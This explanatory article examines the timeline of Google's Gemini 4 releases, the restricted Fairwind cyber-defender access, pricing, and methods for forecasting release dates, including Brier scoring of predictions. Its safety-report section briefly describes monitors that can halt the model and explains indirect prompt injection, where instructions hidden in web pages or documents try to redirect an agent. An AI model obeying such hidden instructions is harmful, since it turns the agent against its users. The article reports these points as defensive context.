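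Google announced Gemini 4 Neon and opened it to customers on the same day. The announcement of Gemini 4 Argon and its opening to customers were 13 days apart, so a news story could correctly give either date as its launch.

Google's labels don't settle what counts as a launch. Google's changelog for developers shows that Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 as a "preview", the company's term for a product that is open to customers but not yet final. Google shut it down on 9 March 2026, while it was still a preview. If only general availability counts as a launch, then Google never launched Gemini 3 Pro, even though developers used it for almost four months.

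Google also calls some products "generally available" when most customers can't use them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give that status to a version of Argon for cybersecurity work, which is open only to organizations on an approved list. Here the term means that the product is finished and supported. The ordinary sense, that any paying customer can use the product, is more useful for deciding when Gemini 4 launched.

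### August

A week after Horsey's article, Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind, the laboratory building Gemini 4. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, began reporting directly to Pichai and took charge of Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's developer tools.

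Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation with his longtime colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Google is one of its founding investors.

The change in leadership probably didn't delay Gemini 4 much. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years and was already Google's chief AI architect. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". Google announced Argon 56 days after the messages, which would have given a new leader very little time to start over.

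Google's main model release in August was Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 13 August. It came 23 days after Gemini 3.6 Flash and 20 days before Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was released on 2 September. This pace fits Pichai's July remark about releasing models almost monthly, a remark that was mostly about Flash. Google's changelog for August also lists two speech-to-text models and one that makes and edits video, but no Gemini 4 model.

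The Flash models replaced one another quickly. Google offered 3.7 Flash at an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of December, but on 8 October it withdrew the model and began sending customers' requests to 3.8 Flash.

### From the first hint to general availability

Kavukcuoglu said on 23 September that the release was near. Google published his announcement of Argon at 20:00 UTC on 30 September and said in a short accompanying description that the model was "rolling out soon".

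*Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that Argon was open that day to Google's own teams and to members of the Fairwind Program, which gives trusted defenders early access to Google's strongest models. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) said that developers, businesses and consumers would get the model later, starting with paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers.

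On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that Google was giving developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers access. Google Cloud's release notes for that day also list Argon as generally available, which confirms the date.

### The end of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro in May but never released it. The model has no entry in Google's changelog, Google Cloud's release notes, or Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notes for developers that runs to 3 December.

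Neither Google nor any named person there is known to have confirmed that 3.5 Pro was over, so its end has no official date. The August reports about its fate came from SemiAnalysis and Horsey. Release notes cover products that customers can use, so Google had no need to publish a withdrawal notice for a model it had never released.

Google's later decisions suggest that it had given up on the model. On 2 November it told customers still using Gemini 2.5 Pro that their requests would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. If Google had been about to release a new Pro model, that would have been the natural replacement. Two weeks later, Google Cloud listed the models that customers could run at a discount for non-urgent requests. The list included Argon and Carbon, but the only Pro model on it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still a preview nine months after its release.

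The most reasonable date for the end of 3.5 Pro is 13 October, because from then on customers could buy a Google model stronger than Flash, which they had been waiting for 3.5 Pro to be. Google may well have decided to end 3.5 Pro weeks or months earlier.

### Why defenders came first

A model that can find security flaws in software is useful both to the people who repair them and to the people who exploit them, and the two groups make similar requests. A hospital's security team may ask a model to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and a criminal may ask for the same thing. A model that refuses both is safer but much less useful for defense.

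Google's solution was to make two versions of Argon. The public version has guardrails that block dangerous requests. Google reserved the other version, which has no cyber guardrails, for its own teams and the Fairwind Program.

Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, introduced the program on 2 September. (Riley gives 3 September, but Flynn is Google's vice president for security and privacy, and his post has the earlier date.) Google began with the partners that it considered most important to society:

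- governments and national cybersecurity authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure, such as healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- technology companies whose software many others depend on

The last group matters most for everyone outside the program. If the maker of widely used software fixes a flaw, all of its users benefit, including small organizations that would never qualify for Fairwind.

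Organizations apply through their contact at Google Cloud. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks each applicant's background, including its security history and record of ethical conduct. Members can then do work that would otherwise look suspicious, such as simulating an authorized attack, taking apart malicious software or working out how a program functions without its source code. They may do this only for defense or academic research.

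Members must also limit access to their own security teams, incident response teams and penetration testers, who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses. They must record which employees use the model, require a login that is hard to steal by phishing, and not share or resell access. These rules are strict for a commercial product, but Google needs them because one careless member could let an attacker use the unguarded model.

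Google had more than 650 partners when Flynn's post came out, four weeks before Argon. The partners started with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which they could use in CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing security flaws. Google DeepMind describes the cyber models as open to "a set of" the partners, and Zorz used similar words about Argon, so the 650 figure is not a count of Argon's first users.

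Flynn argued that early access gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers get the same abilities. In the announcement, Google gave the example of the security company Wiz, which used Argon to scan public infrastructure. Google reported that the model found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. Zorz pointed out that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

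The head start for Argon was only 13 days. Flynn wrote that defenders can now produce a tested repair in minutes instead of weeks, but a hospital still has to install it, and many organizations take far longer than 13 days to do that. The better argument for the program is that attackers got only a version with guardrails on 13 October. Defenders keep their advantage until those guardrails fail or another developer releases an equally capable model without them.

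Google had other reasons to wait. In the announcement, Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing abilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers, and it was taking part in a voluntary process that gives the US government access to models before release. It was also strengthening its safeguards against use of the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

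The restricted release also let Google present its flagship soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models, without yet needing the computing power to serve every customer. There is no direct evidence that these benefits influenced the schedule. But Google was short of computing power that summer and under pressure from investors, so safety may not have been the only reason for restricting the release.

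### The safety report

Google published two accounts of Argon's safety in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the day Argon became generally available, sets out the company's approach. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) assesses in detail three kinds of misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. Outside testers took part in all three misuse assessments.

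Google judges these risks against thresholds. Google DeepMind (2024) defined a Critical Capability Level as the lowest level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The company tests its models regularly so that it has some warning before one reaches that level. In 2026 it added an earlier threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this threshold leads to an assessment and suitable safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical. Google used both thresholds to assess Argon's weapons and loss-of-control risks.

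On loss of control, Google found that Argon does not significantly speed up AI research and development as a whole, but that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. AI research matters to this risk because a model that could do it alone might produce stronger successors faster than people could check them. The findings are fairly reassuring about Argon, but less so about later models, since the automated share could grow.

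Even after 13 October, Google restricted the version without cyber guardrails to the Fairwind list, so it evidently thought the model's hacking ability was too dangerous to offer to everyone without those guardrails. This does not prove that Argon had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, because a cautious company could restrict a model before that point.

Google was also willing to sell Argon to the public despite the biological risk, as long as safeguards were in place. Its report assesses how well the safeguards against biological misuse and cyberattacks cover dangerous requests and resist attempts to get around them. It includes no such assessment for manipulation. The version for Fairwind members removes only the cyber guardrails, so the protections against biological misuse presumably apply to them too.

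Google also uses separate monitors that follow Argon's reasoning and actions as it works, and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user wanted. Google says Argon resists indirect prompt injection better than any of its earlier models. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will obey them.

### Price and output limit

Argon's introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It doubled to $4 and $20 when the introductory period ended on 30 November. The output price also applies to the model's thinking tokens, most of which the customer never reads. A request with 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens cost $0.90 in November and costs $1.80 in December.

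Customers pay 95% less for cached input, text that Google has already processed and stored, such as a long manual sent with every question. Cached input now costs $0.20 per million tokens.

The largest technical change was the limit on output, which rose from about 64,000 tokens per response in earlier Gemini models to about a million in Argon. Google wanted the higher limit for long jobs, which may take hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning and output. In one such project, Argon agents rewrote 32,000 lines of a video decoder in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The new decoder ran 2.7 times as fast as the earlier Rust version and produced identical video.

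The exact limit is 1,048,576 tokens, and the input and output share it:

maximum output = 1,048,576 − input tokens

A customer who sends 300,000 tokens of documents therefore leaves room for 748,576 tokens of thinking, calls to other software and the final answer. The model delivers this output in segments of at most 65,536 tokens, and the customer's software has to request each continuation. A response of the maximum length takes 16 segments and would cost about $21 at the December price.

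### The later Gemini 4 models

Sources disagree about whether Gemini 4 Carbon came out in late October, when Google announced it, or on 10 November, when it became available. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 28 October and called it Google's strongest. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 10 November that it was open to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Google Cloud's notes also date general availability to 10 November and have no October entry for Carbon. A table of release dates should therefore give 10 November, unless it also dates Argon to 30 September.

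Argon and Carbon each became generally available 13 days after being announced. Google dropped the restricted stage for the next two models.

| Model | Announced (2026) | Generally available | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | $2 / $10 until 30 November, then $4 / $20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | $2 / $10 until 30 November, then $4 / $20 |
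| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 18 November | $3 / $15 |

Hydrogen is the everyday model of the family. It costs the same as Gemini 3.6 Flash did in July, and Google wrote a guide for customers moving to it from Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it seems to be Flash's successor under a new name. Developers can use it for free, within limits. Neon costs more than Hydrogen and less than Carbon, and Google recommends it to customers who want a faster, cheaper model than Carbon. Hydrogen and Neon have a fourth thinking level, "xhigh", which Argon and Carbon lack.

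Google released the ordinary version of Neon to the public on 18 November and the cyber version to Fairwind members five days later, reversing the order it had used for Argon. Google may have seen less need to give defenders a head start because they already had the cyber version of Carbon, a model it had advertised for its cybersecurity skills.

On 2 December Google released Gemini 4 Live, which holds spoken conversations. It starts speaking more than three times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Live. It normally answers at once, but developers can have it reason in the background about harder questions. A companion model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, translates speech between more than 70 languages and begins in under two seconds. Each model costs the same per token as its predecessor.

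By then, Google was already retiring Argon. From 15 December, it will send all requests for Argon to Carbon at the same price per token. Customers could still pay more, because Carbon can use more tokens thinking about complex tasks. By that date, Argon will have been generally available for 63 days. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* has an early December entry on what people are building with Gemini 4, and it names Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon but not Argon.

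### How far off August was

The last launch date consistent with Horsey's headline was 31 August. The table shows the number of days from then to each event that could reasonably be called the launch of Gemini 4.

| Meaning of "launch" | Date (2026) | Days late |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 30 September | 30 |
| Restricted access for defenders | 30 September | 30 |
| General availability to paying customers | 13 October | 43 |
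| Consumer access on a paid plan | 13 October | 43 |
| Free use by developers (Hydrogen) | 12 November | 73 |

The prediction of an August launch was wrong whether "launch" means announcement or general availability. The article appeared on 29 July, 33 days before the end of August. The announcement came 63 days after the article, nearly twice as long as the article had allowed, and general availability came after 76 days.

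The August date could be right only if "launch" included use inside Google. Thousands of employees were using Argon by 30 September, and some may have started in August. But by that standard, Gemini 3.5 Pro had launched by May, although customers never got access to it.

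## Estimating a release date from outside a company

Horsey gave no reasons for expecting Gemini 4 in August. The best argument one can put together from his article has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Google was testing Gemini 4 in public by 29 July.
2. Google releases a model within weeks of testing it in public.
3. Google would therefore release Gemini 4 in August.

The conclusion follows if "within weeks" means within 33 days, the time left until the end of August. The testers had more likely found Gemini 3.5 Pro, so it is doubtful that Google was testing Gemini 4 in public. Google's record with other models shows how soon a release tends to follow a public test.

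### From first sighting to release

| Model | First credible sighting of a test | Open to customers | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingfall | About 5 June 2025 | Never under that name | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | May 2026 | Never | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 20 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | About 23 |
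| Krypton | 9 November 2026 | Not by early December | Nearly four weeks so far |

Krypton is too recent to count. Three of the other five (60%) were open to customers within 33 days. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

Even 60% is probably too high. After a launch, people look back for early sightings of the model, but few trace test models that disappeared. Google may also have put several versions of 3.5 Pro on Arena, and each would count as another model that it tested but never released. Google had said only eight days before Horsey's article that pre-training for Gemini 4 was under way, whereas the models that came out quickly were presumably almost finished when people found them.

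Gemini 3.5 Pro is the clearest counterexample, because Google confirmed that partners were testing it. A company tests a model partly to decide whether to release it, and may decide not to. Kan and colleagues told clients on 9 July that, according to industry talk, 3.5 Pro was roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.5. That would have put it behind GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, and well behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If the talk was right, more testing would not have brought a release much closer.

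The probability of an August launch was roughly the chance that the testers had found Gemini 4, multiplied by the chance that Google would release a tested model in time. If those chances were 20% and 60%, the result is 12%. The small chance of a launch without any public test would add a little. An estimate this low justified mentioning August as a possibility, but not putting it in a headline.

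Even if World of AI had seen a document with a date in it, that would not have settled the release date either. In October 2025 an X user posted an image of a table, supposedly from inside Google, that listed a "Marketing milestone" for Gemini 3.0 on 22 October. *Google Gemini 3.0 launch date is October 22* (Çıtak, 2025) reported on the table eight days before that date. Its headline stated the date as fact, but the article said only that the model could launch then. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 27 days after the date in the table. The table may have been fake, or Google may have changed a real plan.

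### Adding up the stages

Another way to estimate a date is to start from the beginning of pre-training and add the time each stage should take:

release date = start of pre-training + pre-training + post-training + safety testing

The sum tends to come out a little late, because the stages can overlap.

The length of pre-training is the number of operations divided by the number that the chips complete per second. Wolfenstein (2026), in *Gemini 4*, cites a figure of 42.5 exaflops, or 4.25 × 10^19 operations per second, for Google's Ironwood chips. This is the speed of a full cluster of 9,216 chips at low numerical precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of it. The hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model discussed earlier needed 3.6 × 10^26 operations, so on one cluster it would take

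3.6 × 10^26 / (0.4 × 4.25 × 10^19) ≈ 2.1 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 245 days

Five clusters would need 49 days, if the work divides evenly between them.

The best guide in July to how long the later stages would take was 3.5 Pro, which was in use inside Google on 19 May and still in testing 63 days later. Adding 63 days to the 49 for five clusters gives 112 days, which points to 10 November 2026 when counted from 21 July. With one cluster, the total is 308 days, which points to 25 May 2027. The estimate therefore shifts by more than six months depending on how many chips Google used, which outsiders don't know.

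Gemini 3 took a long time by this measure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for the Gemini 3 family, meaning that the training data contains little or nothing from after that date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro ten months later. Engineers usually collect most of the data before pre-training begins, so all the stages together can have taken roughly ten months at most. Ten months from 21 July 2026 would again be May 2027.

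FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* assumed that pre-training started on 21 July, and allowed for standard evaluation times and disruption from the changes at Google DeepMind. Its median estimate for general availability was 15 June 2027, with a 10% chance of release by 15 March 2027 and a 10% chance that the model would still be unavailable after 15 February 2028. Google opened Argon to customers 153 days before 15 March 2027.

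One likely mistake was to treat the day Google mentioned the run as the day it began. Development may also be getting faster. Shao reported that when Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, it wrote that AI agents had sped up the work in long-running loops that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". If agents are doing more of the development, earlier development times will be a poor guide to later ones.

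### Which training run produced Argon

Google announced Argon 71 days after it posted that pre-training had started, and opened it to customers after 84 days. These figures measure how long the stages took only if Argon came from that run and the run began on the day of the post.

Google staff had a working version of Argon well before the launch. *Gemini 4 Argon上线，谷歌重回第一梯队，但员工争议与成本窗口并存* (姜, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng.com, reported on 14 October that more than 100,000 employees were using it in their daily work. Over the previous four weeks, engineering teams' AI agents had submitted 35% more code, and nearly a third fewer code changes had to be reversed. Google had therefore probably given many employees the model by mid-September, about 56 days after the July post.

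If pre-training had begun on 21 July, Google would have had those eight weeks to finish it and do enough post-training for everyday use. That is possible with enough chips, but the run more likely began weeks or months earlier. Pichai praised Gemini 4's progress on 22 July, which would have been odd if the run had started only the day before.

Argon could also have come from an earlier, smaller run, with Google keeping the results of its "most ambitious" run for later models. Argon's low price and Google's decision to replace it with Carbon so soon would both fit that explanation. But Google could have made both models from the same base model, so Carbon's announcement four weeks after Argon's is not evidence of a second run.

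Google is not known to have said which run produced Argon, but its model cards include an entry on where a model comes from. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The same statement about Argon would rule out a reworked Gemini 3, but not an earlier Gemini 4 run.

Argon's knowledge cutoff might not settle the question either. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash has information up to March 2026 in some subjects but only up to January 2025 in others. Google probably added newer data to an older base model, so a recent cutoff doesn't prove that pre-training was recent.

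The simplest explanation is that Argon came from the training run Google announced, and that this run was well under way by 21 July. Pichai told investors that Google was training Gemini 4, and the next flagship it released was called Gemini 4. If this is right, the whole process took longer than 84 days, and using that number to predict the next generation will give too early a date. EconoTimes' *Pichai Expects Gemini 5.0 to Improve on Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Pichai expects a substantial advance from Gemini 5.0 but gave no timetable.

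### Intervals between generations

9to5Google's estimate of November or December needed no information about training. Google released the first Gemini in December 2023, Gemini 2 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 in November 2025, so the intervals were about 12 and 11 months. Adding those intervals to November 2025 gives October or November 2026. Argon became generally available in October, 11 months after Gemini 3.

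This method accounts for the usual delays, which people tend to leave out when they add up stages, because past intervals already include them. But there were only two intervals, too few to show how much they vary. The method also doesn't use news, so someone applying it in July would have given the same answer whether Google had just started pre-training or almost finished the model.

Argon became generally available 43 days after the end of August, the month Horsey gave, and 19 days before the start of the period 9to5Google named. By that measure, 9to5Google's estimate, which was based on intervals, was clearly better than Horsey's. The two were about equally far from the announcement on 30 September, which came 30 days after the end of August and 32 days before the start of November.

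Wolfenstein had used the same method in January to estimate a release in the fourth quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027. General availability on 13 October fell within that period, and the announcement came one day before it. But the article wrongly dates Gemini 2 to early 2024. With that date, the intervals between releases would have been a few months and nearly two years, so there would have been no annual pattern to extend. Wolfenstein also warned that extending a past pattern is a "dangerous fallacy", because a breakthrough or an unexpected obstacle can move a release by months.

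### Prediction markets

On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a share. People therefore read the price as a probability.

Orrery's *Gemini 4.0 released by August 31, 2026?*, a page that tracks the market, listed a share in a Gemini 4 release by the end of August at 14 cents at 06:08 UTC on 3 August, five days after Horsey's article. That price implied a chance of about 14%, close to the rough 12% calculated above.

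The agreement means little, because hardly anyone was trading. The price had fallen from 41 cents to 14 in a day. People had bet about $565 since the market opened, about $521 of it in the last 24 hours, so the earlier price was based on less than $45 of trades. The best offers to buy and to sell were 17 cents apart. If 14 cents was the midpoint, a buyer would have paid 22.5 cents and a seller would have received 5.5 cents. The price history begins on 29 July, the day of Horsey's article, but too little money was bet to tell whether the rumor affected the price.

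The rules of the bet also required Google to make the model accessible to the general public. A closed beta did not count, so restricted access for cyber defenders would not have been enough. One sentence in the rules refers to a "Gemini 4.0 Flash model", while the title and the other sentences refer to Gemini 4.0. Google has not released a Gemini 4 model called Flash, and a trader who took that sentence literally would have been betting on a different event.

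Orrery's *Gemini 4.0 released by June 30, 2026?* gives a price of 10 cents on 25 April for a similar market on whether Google would release Gemini 4 by 30 June. That market had about $7,800 in open orders, compared with $581 in the August one, so its price was harder for one person to move. MindStudio's *Gemini 4 Release Date* cites prediction markets at roughly 85% for a release by 30 November. The page mentions the August change of leadership and became outdated when Google announced Argon, so the figure comes from August or September. It also says the signs point to "late 2025", evidently a mistake for 2026, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

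Market prices can reflect inside knowledge. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them (Drew, *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*). If insiders are betting, the price may be better evidence than any public rumor. But insiders had little to gain from the August market for Gemini 4. Someone who knew that Google would not launch in August would have paid about 94.5 cents for a "no" share that would pay $1, and could have traded against only a few hundred dollars' worth of orders.

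### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For one forecast, it is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Google did not release Gemini 4 in August, so a forecast of 6% scores 0.06² = 0.0036 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who says 50% always scores 0.25.

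Horsey's headline has no score because it contains no probability. A reader who took it to mean a 90% chance would have scored 0.81, and one who took "targets" to mean an even chance would have scored 0.25. The other forecasts are easier to score.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by 30 June, market price on 25 April | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Release by 31 August, market price on 2 August | 41% | No | 0.1681 |
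| Release by 31 August, market price on 3 August | 14% | No | 0.0196 |
| Release by 30 November, markets cited by MindStudio | 85% | Yes | 0.0225 |
| Release by 30 November, FutureSearch | Under 10% | Yes | Over 0.81 |

The August market's score was more than eight times better on 3 August than a day earlier, after only about $521 of trading. FutureSearch's forecast also implied a chance of less than 10% for an August release, which scores below 0.01. That is an excellent score on the August question alone, but the forecast was right about August only because it expected Gemini 4 far too late.

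A forecast gets the worst possible score, 1, if it rules out something that then happens. Kan and colleagues risked that score on a different question when they wrote on 7 August that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index 82 days later. If that counts as reaching the state of the art, their forecast scores 1.

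The Brier score rewards honesty in the long run. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect an average score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the same for everyone, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so nobody can improve their expected score by exaggerating.

The worse forecaster can easily get the better score on a single event. Suppose the true chance of an August launch was 20%, and that Anna said 20% while Ben said 6%. Anna is the better forecaster, because her expected score is 0.16 and Ben's is about 0.18 (lower is better). But Ben gets the better score whenever the launch doesn't happen, which is 80% of the time. They would have to repeat these forecasts for roughly 90 independent possible launches, each with the same 20% chance, before Anna had a 95% chance of being ahead.

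The three market prices for June, August and November all concern the same launch, so they are not independent tests. Their average score of about 0.017 is only slightly better evidence than one good forecast. The forecasters also had different information. Wolfenstein wrote six months before Google mentioned Gemini 4, while the traders in August knew that pre-training was under way. Ranking stages, intervals and markets properly would take many launches from several companies, with every forecast recorded as a probability on the same day and for the same definition of "launch".
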